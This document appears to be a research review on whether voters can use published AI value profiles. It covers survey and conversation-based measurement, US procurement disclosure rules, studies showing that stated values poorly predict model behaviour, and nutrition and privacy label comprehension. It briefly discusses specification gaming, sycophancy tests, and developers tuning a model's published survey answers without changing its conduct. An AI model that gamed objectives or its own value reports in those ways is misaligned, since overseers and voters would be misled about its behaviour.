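# Can voters use information about an AI system's values? Evidence from comprehension and deliberation studies

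## What an AI value profile is and what voters could do with one

An AI value profile is a public summary of what an AI system favours on contested questions, those with no neutral answer. It can consist of scores, a chart or a text. These systems are mostly chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. People ask chatbots about taxes, religion and candidates, and governments buy the same models for public services, so a model's leanings can affect people who never chose to use it. Publishing a profile helps those people little unless they can understand it and act on it sensibly.

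*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) used a very simple profile, a bar chart shown to people before a writing exercise. The researchers put fifteen questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, at least ten times each. They averaged the answers on rating scales and took the most common answer on multiple-choice questions. One part of the chart covered six areas of life. Family, friends and work were rated "very important", leisure time "rather important", religion "not very important" and politics "not important at all". On other questions, GPT-4o's answers ranked freedom above security and rated the importance of God at 7 out of 10.

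A chatbot has no family or job, so the chart cannot mean what it would mean for a person. Read literally, it records which answers a model tends to give to survey questions. Gao and colleagues write of "framed" values, and they meant the chart to signal that an AI system can carry values, not to capture those values in full. The answers also give some reason for caution, since a low score for religion fits poorly with a 7 for God.

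### Four forms

Survey scores have a big advantage for voters because people can answer the same questions and compare their answers with the model's. The scores are also subject to the errors of survey methods, and a model's answers to a questionnaire may poorly predict how it behaves elsewhere.

Researchers can instead count the values that appear in real conversations. *Values in the Wild* (2025) sorts the values it found into five groups: practical values such as efficiency and quality (31.4 per cent), values about knowledge and careful thinking (22.2 per cent), social values (21.4 per cent), protective values such as safety (13.9 per cent) and personal values such as self-expression (11.1 per cent). These counts stay closer to what a model does for its users, but at this level of summary they are nearly useless to a voter who wants to know how the model handles immigration or abortion.

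A political slant score places a model on a scale from left to right. Anyone can read such a score at a glance, but it doesn't show whether the lean comes from answers about taxes or about marriage. *AI Transparency* (Burtell and Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, cites a study that gave 24 models 11 political orientation tests, including the Political Compass. Twenty-three models leaned left, and the makers of the other had tuned it to give right-leaning answers. The brief is an advocacy document and reports these results secondhand.

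The remaining form of profile is the developer's own written rules for its model. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec", and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its model Claude. Rules can explain how a model ought to treat a disputed topic, which no score does, but they record what the developer intends the model to do rather than how it behaves. Burtell and Mahmood complain that most companies publish no such rules, and that even OpenAI and Anthropic leave out the detail an outsider would need to check the model's behaviour against them.

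*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses "value profile" in a different sense, to mean a short written description of one person's values rather than an AI system's. The paper's system writes the description from ratings the person has already given, such as whether a comment counts as hate speech, and then uses it to predict how that person will rate new items.

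### Four decisions

A voter could most obviously use a profile when voting on a measure, or for a party, that would commit the state to a particular AI system, such as one that answers citizens' questions about benefits. Someone who dislikes the benefit office's chatbot usually cannot switch to another, as a bank's customer could by changing banks, and the vote also settles the matter for other people. The profile would be relevant, but so would the system's cost, its accuracy and exactly what the state plans to use it for. A party also stands for many other things, so even a voter who strongly objects to the system may have good reason to vote for the party that wants it.

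Voters may also want to judge officials who have already bought a system. The American government's use of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a current example. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok to federal agencies at $0.42 per agency. A coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's own, warned the White House that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its output about a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. In March 2026 the administration was still expanding Grok's use, including on a Defense Department platform that serves more than 3 million people. A voter who wanted to hold someone responsible would need to know which values Grok's answers favour. They would also need to know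 who approved the purchase, what those officials had seen beforehand and which other models were on offer, none of which a value profile covers.

Choosing a chatbot for election information is a more private decision. The person who reads the profile gets the benefit and can switch chatbots immediately. They need evidence of how the model answers questions about parties and policies, so a slant score with a breakdown by issue would serve them better than a company's statement of its ideals.

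Finally, citizens can help set a system's values by answering a public consultation or joining a mini-public, a small group chosen by lot to learn about an issue, discuss it and report a view. For these people, a profile is more like a draft they can amend. Written rules suit this purpose well, whereas a bar chart can alert a group to the low score for religion but contains no text for them to revise.

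### What developers disclose now, and to whom

In the United States, the most developed disclosure rules concern government purchases, and the documents they call for go to officials. On 11 December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which guides how federal agencies spend, issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo implements "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order that President Trump signed that July. The order sets two principles for the LLMs that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" calls for factual accuracy and open acknowledgement of uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user prompts those judgements or they are "readily accessible to the end user". The second exception can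 allow a slant that the order would otherwise forbid, if the developer discloses it to the user.

Agencies must request four things from anyone selling them an LLM:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card, the developer's documents on matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or guides for users
- a channel through which users can report outputs that breach the two principles

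A vendor could supply all four without describing the model's values. An agency may request more if it thinks its planned use calls for it, and this optional material could include something like a value profile. OMB's optional list includes the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. OMB also notes that agencies may want extra documents for models that the public uses directly.

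All of this material goes to the agency, and OMB does not require the agency or the vendor to publish it. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 2026 letter to its contracting officers, turns the memo into contract terms. Under its standard clause, a system's default behaviour must not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must test for such bias and give the government summary results on request. In Europe, the law requires that people be told they are talking to an AI, but this disclosure does not cover what the AI favours.

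Hickok objects that this leaves vendors to assess their own models, out of public view. OMB sets no minimum level of detail for the cards, so a vendor can comply with generic answers. Complaints from users go to the vendor, which has an interest in the outcome. Hickok points out that the model card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Like any voter, Hickok cannot see what "government versions" of these models companies have supplied, or the results of any tests that officials ran on them.

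The memo lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. It was still in force in late October 2026, when the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language, as Harper reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). Contract language has changed more at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies and issued a new AI clause effective 19 October 2026. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually. They have seven days to tell the government about any change that materially increases bias, and the government reserves the right to run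 its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". If officials run such tests, that will address part of Hickok's complaint about self-assessment, but voters will see the results only if someone decides to release them.

### The case for telling the public

Burtell and Mahmood want Congress to require the largest developers to publish a "system specification" for each model. It would describe the model's training objectives and intended values, its policies for different kinds of content, its known limitations and any later modifications that shape its output. Developers would also have to publish their test results on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Burtell and Mahmood argue that "the American people deserve to know where the dial is set", but under their proposal the government would not prescribe a political position for any model.

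Burtell and Mahmood expect disclosure to work through two channels. In the courts, plaintiffs could compare a company's safeguards with those its competitors had disclosed. In the market, consumers who learned that a company was steering its model towards a political goal could choose another model. The legal channel needs only a few expert readers, but the market channel needs many ordinary consumers to read the disclosures or to trust intermediaries who do. For child safety, Burtell and Mahmood expect campaign groups to act as intermediaries by turning technical results into something like film ratings. For political values, they mostly assume that consumers will compare models themselves. Much of their argument depends on that assumption, which can be tested.

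There is also a philosophical case, based on legitimacy rather than consumer choice. A state that uses an AI system in decisions about people owes those people reasons to accept it. Explaining how engineers built the system does not provide those reasons, because the development process is a poor guide to how a trained model will behave. Accuracy figures are not enough either, because people judge a procedure partly by whether it gave them a hearing and took their needs into account. Advocates of value-based transparency conclude that the public should learn which values the designers considered and how well the finished system reflects them. On this view, a developer's written rules are at most half of a profile, which must also include measurements of the system's behaviour.

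Even a candid developer will miss some of a system's values. *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* identifies three places where values enter a system. Designers choose what problem the system should solve, and they decide how much evidence is enough, given the harm that different errors would do. Values also enter through "specification gaming", in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective in a way that nobody intended. Designers can easily report their choice of problem, but a statement of their values will not include a leaning that arises from specification gaming, because nobody chose it.

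Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be politically neutral. If they are right, this answers a defender of the American memo who might say that neutral models would need no profile. In their view, the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate view is itself a position and declining to take a side tends to help the stronger side. Training data and the people who rate a model's answers add their own biases. Replies also vary by chance, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a slanted answer in a particular conversation.

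Fisher and colleagues still propose eight ways for developers to approximate neutrality, ranging from refusing a question to setting out every reasonable view. Two of these, labelling a single response as slanted and labelling a whole system, amount to value disclosure. They rate labels well for clarity and for leaving the user in control, but badly for safety and fairness, because the slanted content still reaches the user.

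Their argument is also a problem for profiles. A slant score is measured from a centre that the test's designers have to pick, so a score of zero means only that a model sits at the midpoint of that test. This is a reason to prefer a profile that lists a model's positions issue by issue over a certificate that calls the model neutral.

### A yardstick

According to *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, transparency exists when relevant, understandable information is accessible to a particular audience and sufficient for that audience's purpose. A bias report can therefore be transparent to a procurement officer but not to a voter. To use a value profile, voters must notice it, understand it, judge whether it is reliable, compare it with their own values, and respond selectively.

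A voter will not notice the bar chart if it is in the annex to a contract. Voters may also feel that they understand the chart when they don't, so comprehension has to be tested with a task or with questions that have right answers. For example, voters might be asked whether "politics: not important at all" means that the chatbot's answers about politics are balanced. The correct answer is no. To judge whether the chart is reliable, a voter needs some idea of who made it, how they made it, and whether the model's behaviour matches it. Even when both sides have answered the same questionnaire, a voter comparing them still has to decide which differences matter. A gap on leisure time may matter less to them than a gap on religion.

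Selective response means changing one's judgement or behaviour when, and only when, the profile gives good reason to. A person who learns that a chatbot leans left on economics has reason to double-check its account of a tax plan, but not the opening hours it gives for a polling station. The same applies to AI that the state buys. OMB observes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, so a voter who punished an official over that tool's political slant would be responding to the wrong thing. A fall in reliance, the extent to which people adopt what an AI suggests, is weak evidence of good use on its own, because people may simply have become warier of everything the system produces. Most of the evidence on these five steps comes from AI users, and direct experiments on voters are lacking.

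## How value profiles are made and whether they predict behaviour

An inaccurate profile will mislead even a voter who fully understands it. Researchers make most profiles by asking a model survey questions or by classifying the values in its replies to real users. Both methods produce numbers that look precise, but survey answers in particular have not reliably predicted how a model behaves elsewhere.

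### Asking survey questions many times

To use the survey method, researchers have to adapt a questionnaire written for people. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 questions based on the World Values Survey to four small open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Libovický dropped questions about income, health and personal experience, which a chatbot would probably refuse to answer, and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life".

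The researcher then asks the model for a number on a scale. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a 3 one time and a 4 the next. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which draws on 150,000 model queries, describes a model's expressed values as "a distribution, not a fixed point". To account for this variation, researchers usually repeat each question and publish the average.

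An average of a few answers can still be some way off. Suppose a model answers one item on a five-point scale 10 times, and the answers have a standard deviation of 1, meaning that they typically fall about a point from their average. The standard error measures how far the average of 10 answers is likely to be from the average of an endless series. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers:

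1 / √10 ≈ 0.32

When a voter compares two models, both averages have this error, so the standard error of the gap between them is √(0.32² + 0.32²), or about 0.45. The gap must be roughly twice that, about 0.9 points, to be distinguishable from chance at the 95 per cent level. Two models that score 3.0 and 3.8 may therefore not differ at all. With 100 answers from each model, the threshold falls to about 0.3.

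A chart with many items is also more likely to show a gap that arose by luck. If two identical models each answered 15 unrelated questions, there would be a 54 per cent chance that at least one gap between them passed the 95 per cent test. A reader who scans a chart for the biggest gap is therefore quite likely to pick one that reflects no real difference between the models.

Asking each question more times solves much of this problem and takes little compute. Libovický needed about 100 answers per question for a stable comparison between a model and a human population, whereas most earlier studies had used between 1 and 10. The chart Gao and colleagues showed participants was based on at least 10.

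Researchers can also remove the randomness by making the model always choose its most likely next word. The standard error then drops to zero, but the result may be less typical of the model. In one of Libovický's tests, Mistral 7B gave its reasons before each answer. With ordinary random sampling, its average answers were about as close to American opinion as those of another Western country. Without the randomness, its answers were further from American opinion than Iran's are.

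### Errors that repetition leaves in place

The margin of error in the example covers only chance variation in answers to one fixed question. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed how much variation a change of wording can add. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four possible answers, none of them neutral. They switched off the randomness in the model's answers and asked for its "opinion", "view" or "perspective" in ten versions that meant the same thing.

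GPT-3.5's economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 between two of these versions, and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4, a larger shift than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. Both models in this experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording.

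Forcing a model to choose can create a position that it would not otherwise express. Three of the four GPT models that Röttger and colleagues tested gave no usable answers when they were not told to pick an option. The team read 100 unusable replies from ten models and found that 95 per cent said the model could not express an opinion and 63 per cent argued both sides. A chart of forced answers would show a definite stance for a model that mostly sets out the arguments when it is not forced to choose.

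Newer models also avoid choosing when they can. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two abstract values mattered more and allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". The share of these neutral answers ranged from 48 to 100 per cent across models.

The language of the survey may also cause errors, though there is less evidence on this. Libovický ran the survey in English, German and Czech and found that asking in a country's own language was only weakly and inconsistently related to how closely the answers matched that country's opinion. The study covered three European languages and four small models, which is too few to settle the question for a multilingual electorate.

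### Counting values in real conversations

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* uses conversations instead of questionnaires. It started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude between 18 and 25 February 2025, 91 per cent of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A Claude model removed the mainly factual ones, leaving 308,210.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values that the assistant showed in each conversation, including values it never stated. For example, if a user complained that a job did not suit them and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". This produced 3,307 different labels, which a clustering program sorted by similarity into 266 groups, then 26, then the five broad groups used for the percentages in the previous section. The most common individual values were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism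 (22.9 per cent) and transparency (17.4 per cent).

With so many conversations, sampling error is very small, about 0.15 percentage points either way on the figure for helpfulness. The larger risk is misclassification. Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8 per cent of the time, but the researchers acknowledge that a Claude model may be predisposed to see helpfulness in Claude's replies.

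The counts also depend partly on the users. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. When Claude supported a value that the user had expressed, it repeated the same value in 20.1 per cent of cases. Two companies could therefore publish different counts only because their customers ask for different things. The method also needs many real conversations, so it cannot produce a profile before a model is released. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the conversations are private.

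### From answers to conduct

Economists distinguish between the preferences people state and those their choices reveal, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A survey profile records a model's stated preferences. Libovický notes that surveys of people rely on the assumption that answers reflect behaviour, and that this is not guaranteed for a model.

Röttger and colleagues had already found that models took different positions again when they could respond to the propositions in free text. A year later, *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reported that models described their personalities consistently, but that these descriptions did not reliably predict behaviour in later tasks.

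Perhaps the questions were too general. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* on 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. The models completed tasks that measured risk-taking, honesty about their own confidence, sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions) and implicit bias. They also answered either a standard personality questionnaire or questions about the specific behaviour each task measured.

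The personality questionnaire did not predict any behaviour. When the specific questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40, excluding implicit bias, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. That is about as strong as the correlation between people's stated intentions and their actions.

A published profile is more like an answer from a separate conversation, where stated values mostly stopped predicting behaviour. The correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Across all the tasks, only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link between stated values and behaviour. For implicit bias, stronger stated intentions to avoid bias were associated with more stereotyped behaviour.

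These correlations come from comparing each model with itself under slightly different settings, but a voter will usually want to compare one model with another. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They turned 155 statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 realistic dilemmas and collected 20 replies to each dilemma from every model. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking it, while all ten human judges preferred to wait.

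Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but in dilemmas that divided the human judges, most models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. Models that rated themselves less impulsive than others also often recommended the impulsive option more frequently. However, the researchers told the models to commit to a single course of action, so the results describe advice to a user who insists on a clear answer.

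The models' behaviour was quite consistent. Even where people split evenly, repeated replies from the same model agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time in most cases. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. The models chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each rated on four attributes. A simple statistical formula, fitted to a model's earlier choices, predicted 80.4 per cent of its new ones. But the attribute the model named as decisive matched the one the formula identified only 61 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to build profiles from what models do rather than from how they describe themselves.

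The size of the gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends on the test, so a developer could publish only the most favourable result without misreporting anything. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of 16 abstract values with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose every time. It rose to about 0.7 when neutral answers were available for the abstract questions only, because this removed weak preferences from the ranking. When neutral answers were available in both parts, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

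Survey answers and behaviour are partly connected, though. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to give low survey ratings to one value at a time. The models then judged personal disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". On a score of how far the probability of each verdict had moved, the average shift in the expected direction was 5 per cent for Falcon3 7B, 11 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 per cent for Qwen3 8B.

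Conformity was an exception. The survey answers changed, but the verdicts did not change to match. So a developer might be able to improve a model's published answers on some values without changing how it treats users. The experiment shows that training on survey answers can alter conduct, but not that an ordinary model's survey answers predict its conduct.

### The same model in different software

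Many AI systems now work as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as agents, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Each of its 4,335 tasks put two values in conflict, and an AI judge scored the agent's actions using a checklist that psychologists had reviewed. Four of the models also answered matching multiple-choice questions, and the value priorities in their answers differed strikingly from those they showed as agents.

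A model's value scores also depended on the software around it. The team ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 in four "harnesses", the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage its work. Most scores in the study lay between about 2 and 9. In 74 per cent of cases, a model's score on a given value varied by more than one point across the harnesses. Conformity ranked seventh among Claude Sonnet 4.6's values in a basic harness and second in another, OpenClaw.

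Dong and colleagues conclude that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model family. This somewhat overstates the harness's effect, because they compare swings in single values with differences between models' averages, and averages naturally vary less. Still, a profile of GPT-5.4 as a chatbot could be a poor guide to a government benefits service built on it. Some results held across models. In one set of 14 everyday values, privacy came last or second to last for 13 of the 14 models in the basic harness, and third to last for the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

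### Is a direction enough?

This instability is a reason not to publish general profiles. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local rather than global claims", meaning that researchers should test a model as people will use it, with many wordings, and avoid general conclusions about its values. Kocielnik and colleagues likewise warn against relying on self-reports without considering context. A public chart usually omits that context, and voters cannot supply it themselves.

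Defenders of political scores reply that a lean is credible if it appears under very different methods. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test partly on the ground that other questionnaires point the same way. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, went beyond questionnaires and combined four measures:

- how far a model's wording resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress
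- the political slant of its policy recommendations
- the warmth of its comments about 290 public figures
- its results on three political tests, each taken ten times

Rozado put the results on a common scale and averaged them. All 20 chatbots came out left of centre by American standards. Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google model, had the mildest lean and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the strongest. The four measures are not fully independent, because GPT-4o-mini graded both the recommendations and the comments. But the comparison with Congress doesn't use an AI judge, and when Rozado applied it to 48 news outlets, the results correlated at 0.80 with existing ratings of the outlets' bias.

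Role-play produces broadly similar results. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 political scenarios, such as a union drive at work, with growing pressure to take a stand. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), seven models scored between 25 and 39. Grok scored −8, but its results varied too much between scenarios to distinguish this score from zero. No model's overall score shifted by more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last.

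It is doubtful, though, that zero is the true centre of that scale. Khetan and Khetan's three AI judges gave a deliberately balanced text an average score of 15.5. If that is the real centre, Claude's score of 25 is a lean of only about 9 points, and Grok is about 23 points to the right. A correction based on one text is rough, but it shows how much a verdict of "left" or "neutral" can depend on the judge.

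The scores are also too imprecise to rank models with similar results. Claude scored 25 and GPT 29, but their results varied so much across the 20 scenarios that it would take a gap of nearly 7 points to tell them apart. Rozado similarly accepts that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

On balance, the evidence is good enough to report which way most of these models lean, provided that the profile explains what it counts as the centre, but not good enough to rank them. Knowing about a lean that nearly all chatbots share is little help to a voter choosing between them. It is more useful to someone deciding whether to demand that a public agency test a system before buying it.

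### What a profile would have to state

A reader needs a profile's date and the exact version of the model to judge it. Rozado tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and even GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have since been succeeded by newer models. If the profile is meant to inform a vote on a public service, it should also name the harness and any standing instructions, and these should be the same in the tests as in the service.

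It is just as important for readers to know how a value profile was made. If it came from a survey, they need to know the language, how many times the questions were repeated and in how many wordings, whether the model could give a neutral answer, and how often it did. If it came from counting values in conversations, they need to know the dates, the kinds of users and the name of the model that classified the values. The margin of error should cover changes of wording as well as chance, although it only helps readers who know how to interpret it.

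An entry for an imaginary model might look like this:

> Model X, version 3.1, was tested as a chatbot in English in May 2026. It gave 100 answers to each of ten wordings of the statement "The government should reduce income differences". Its average agreement was 3.4 out of 5. Averages for the different wordings ranged from 2.9 to 3.8, each with a margin of error of 0.2. When allowed to stay neutral, the model did so 40 per cent of the time.

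Here the wording of the question affects the model's answers more than chance does, and the model often takes no side. A reader couldn't learn either fact from the score of 3.4 alone. The entry still covers only stated values. A complete entry would also include how the model handled realistic requests about income and taxation in separate conversations or, if nobody had run that test, a warning that the score may not predict the model's behaviour.

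## How well people understand labels on food, privacy and risk

A reader of the entry for Model X has to understand an average, a range, a margin of error and a percentage in one short paragraph. Researchers have spent decades testing whether the public can understand comparable summaries of food, privacy and risk. The most useful of these studies tested readers' comprehension.

### Reading a food label

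The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been designing a nutrition label for the front of food packages. The FDA's *Quantitative Research on Front of Package Labeling on Packaged Foods* (2024) showed 9,200 adults a mock package of cereal, soup or frozen food. They judged whether its levels of saturated fat, sodium and added sugar were low, medium or high. Some packages gave only amounts and percentages of a recommended daily intake, while others had a "Nutrition Info" box with the words "low", "med" or "high".

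People rated the numerical label and the Nutrition Info box equally easy to understand, at 4.08 out of 5. But only 25.5 per cent of those who saw the numerical label judged the sodium level correctly, compared with 59.8 per cent of those who saw the Nutrition Info box. A developer that only asked users whether its value profile was clear could miss a failure of this size.

Even 59.8 per cent is low, because the answer was printed on the box. Accuracy fell sharply for the product with a medium level of sodium, whichever label it carried. Many entries in a value profile will also be in the middle, so voters may have similar trouble understanding that a model leans slightly one way.

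In January 2025 the FDA proposed a compulsory Nutrition Info box on the front of food packages, describing nutrient levels in words and percentages. *Efficacy of front-of-package nutrient labels designed for mandatory implementation in the USA* (Lemmon, Grummon and colleagues, 2026) tested the proposed label on 13,929 adults. Participants saw three branded products at a time and picked the one with the healthiest mix of saturated fat, sodium and added sugar. Without a label, 36.8 per cent of answers were correct, barely better than guessing. With the FDA's label, 83.4 per cent were correct. With a version that dropped the percentages and printed "High" in red, 88.8 per cent were correct, and people answered about 27 seconds faster.

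These very good scores show that a short label can help most people pass a task that most would otherwise fail. However, the participants had just read an explanation of their label and knew which three nutrients to consider, so the scores are best read as what people can do when they pay attention and have had some help.

In the same experiment, the labels had the side effect of making sweets seem healthier. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the healthiness of sweets at 1.86 without a label, 2.39 with the FDA's label and 2.83 with the red version. The labels were accurate, since sweets are high in sugar but low in fat and sodium, but the low fat and sodium ratings seem to have softened the effect of the high sugar rating. A value profile could mislead in the same way. If a model is balanced on nine issues and heavily slanted on abortion, the nine "balanced" entries may make the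 slant look minor, even to a voter who cares mainly about abortion.

No single label design has worked best in every country. *Effects of front-of-package nutrition labelling systems on objective understanding and purchase intention*, a trial of 1,204 people in El Salvador, found that black warning octagons did better than traffic lights. *Comparing the influence of front-of-pack nutrition labels on Saudi consumers' understanding* found that people ranked foods most accurately with Nutri-Score, a single coloured grade. A design for value profiles would need its own tests in the country where people will use it.

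### Who gains from more information

Average scores can hide large differences between readers, partly because readers differ in numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Lemmon and colleagues gave participants four questions that involved reading a nutrition label. Twenty-one per cent answered none correctly, and only 17 per cent answered all four correctly. Voters who read a profile with a margin of error will have a similar spread of skills.

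Information can help everyone and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose 50 per cent of less numerate people and 60 per cent of more numerate people can pick the healthier of two foods. If a label raises these figures to 55 and 80 per cent, both groups gain, but the gap grows from 10 points to 25.

An experiment by Huang, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), *Impact of FDA's proposed front-of-package label and alternative designs on consumer understanding*, found something similar. The researchers showed 5,636 American grocery shoppers six pairs of products and asked which product in each pair was healthier. Each participant saw one of six labelling systems. The comparison group saw "positive" labels, which mark only a food's good points and are already common in American shops. Compared with that group, accuracy was 18.4 percentage points higher with a Nutrition Info label and 10.8 points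 higher with a "spectrum" label, which rates each food overall from least to most healthy.

Income and education did not change these effects, but nutrition literacy, the skill of interpreting nutrition labels, did. With Nutrition Info, people with higher literacy outscored those with lower literacy by 12 to 13 points, according to *To Ensure Success* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, Elsevier. With spectrum labels, the gap was only about 3 points.

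The gap between readers with lower and higher literacy can shrink because the stronger readers do worse, so a smaller gap does not prove that the weaker readers did better. Average accuracy was 7.6 points lower with spectrum labels than with Nutrition Info. By a rough calculation from these figures, if more than about a fifth of the participants had lower literacy, that group also did better with Nutrition Info. Anyone choosing a format for a value profile should therefore look at the scores of lower-literacy readers as well as the gap.

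Lemmon and colleagues found the opposite. All their labels, including the FDA's, tended to help people with lower literacy and less education the most. Two differences between the experiments may explain this. Lemmon and colleagues explained the label before testing people on it, which probably helped those who would otherwise have struggled. Their participants also averaged about 1.9 out of 4 on the literacy questions, compared with 3.3 for Huang's, so many of Huang's "lower-literacy" shoppers may have been fairly ordinary readers by Lemmon's standards. If the explanation made the difference, publishing a profile with a short lesson on how to read it could avoid widening the gap.

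How well people understand a label also depends on how well they know the language it is written in. *An RCT of front-of-package nutrition labels in Latino populations in the US* (Hall, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 3,053 Latino adults, about half of whom had limited English. With a label that named the nutrients a food was high in, 49 per cent of answers about the least healthy product were correct, against 44 per cent with a numerical label. Only people with good English benefited, even though the label had just a few words, and a value profile would probably have many more.

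Nutrition Info, the label people understood best, did not lead them to buy healthier food either. The 5,636 people in Huang's experiment also shopped in a simulated online store with about 5,300 products and a budget of $35. In *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases*, Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) scored the healthiness of each basket from 0 to 100. The average was 58.5 with positive labels and did not change with Nutrition Info, while spectrum labels raised it by 2.4 points. Huang suggested to UT Health Sciences that this may be because shoppers choose quickly and from habit, but slow down when a researcher asks them which food is healthier. People vote less often than they shop, and perhaps more deliberately. The gap between understanding and action could therefore be smaller in voting, but food studies cannot settle whether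 it is.

### Privacy labels

Privacy is closer to values than food is in one respect, because people disagree about how much of their data a company should collect. Patrick Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues designed an early "nutrition label" for privacy, a grid showing how a company collects, uses and shares personal data. *We Need a Standard* (2025) reports that the label helped people find relevant information. *Toward the Cure of Privacy Policy Reading Phobia* (2023) reports that standard labels may also make reading faster and more enjoyable. Finding a fact quickly is a modest test of comprehension, but a voter with one particular concern would need to do little else with a profile.

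The labels worked less well once companies adopted them. Apple has required developers to provide privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020. Studies have found these labels hard to locate and sometimes misleading, and both iPhone and Android users had difficulty understanding their phones' versions in the usability study *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023). Developers also make mistakes when filling in the labels. *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) describes interviews with 12 iPhone app developers, which showed that developers sometimes report too little data collection and sometimes too much. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these errors are, but they do show that a standard format doesn't guarantee accurate contents. An AI developer filling in its own value profile has a harder job than an app developer listing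 the data its app collects.

People may also stop noticing a label that is always there. American alcohol containers have carried the same health warning since 1989. Hall, Ruggles and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer engagement with the US alcohol health warning*, surveyed 1,036 drinkers. About half had noticed the warning the last time they saw a container, and 27 per cent had read it in the past month. Only 4 per cent correctly identified all five of the warning's topics from a list. Laboratory studies of comprehension don't test whether people notice a label, because the researcher puts it in front of them.

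### Words and numbers

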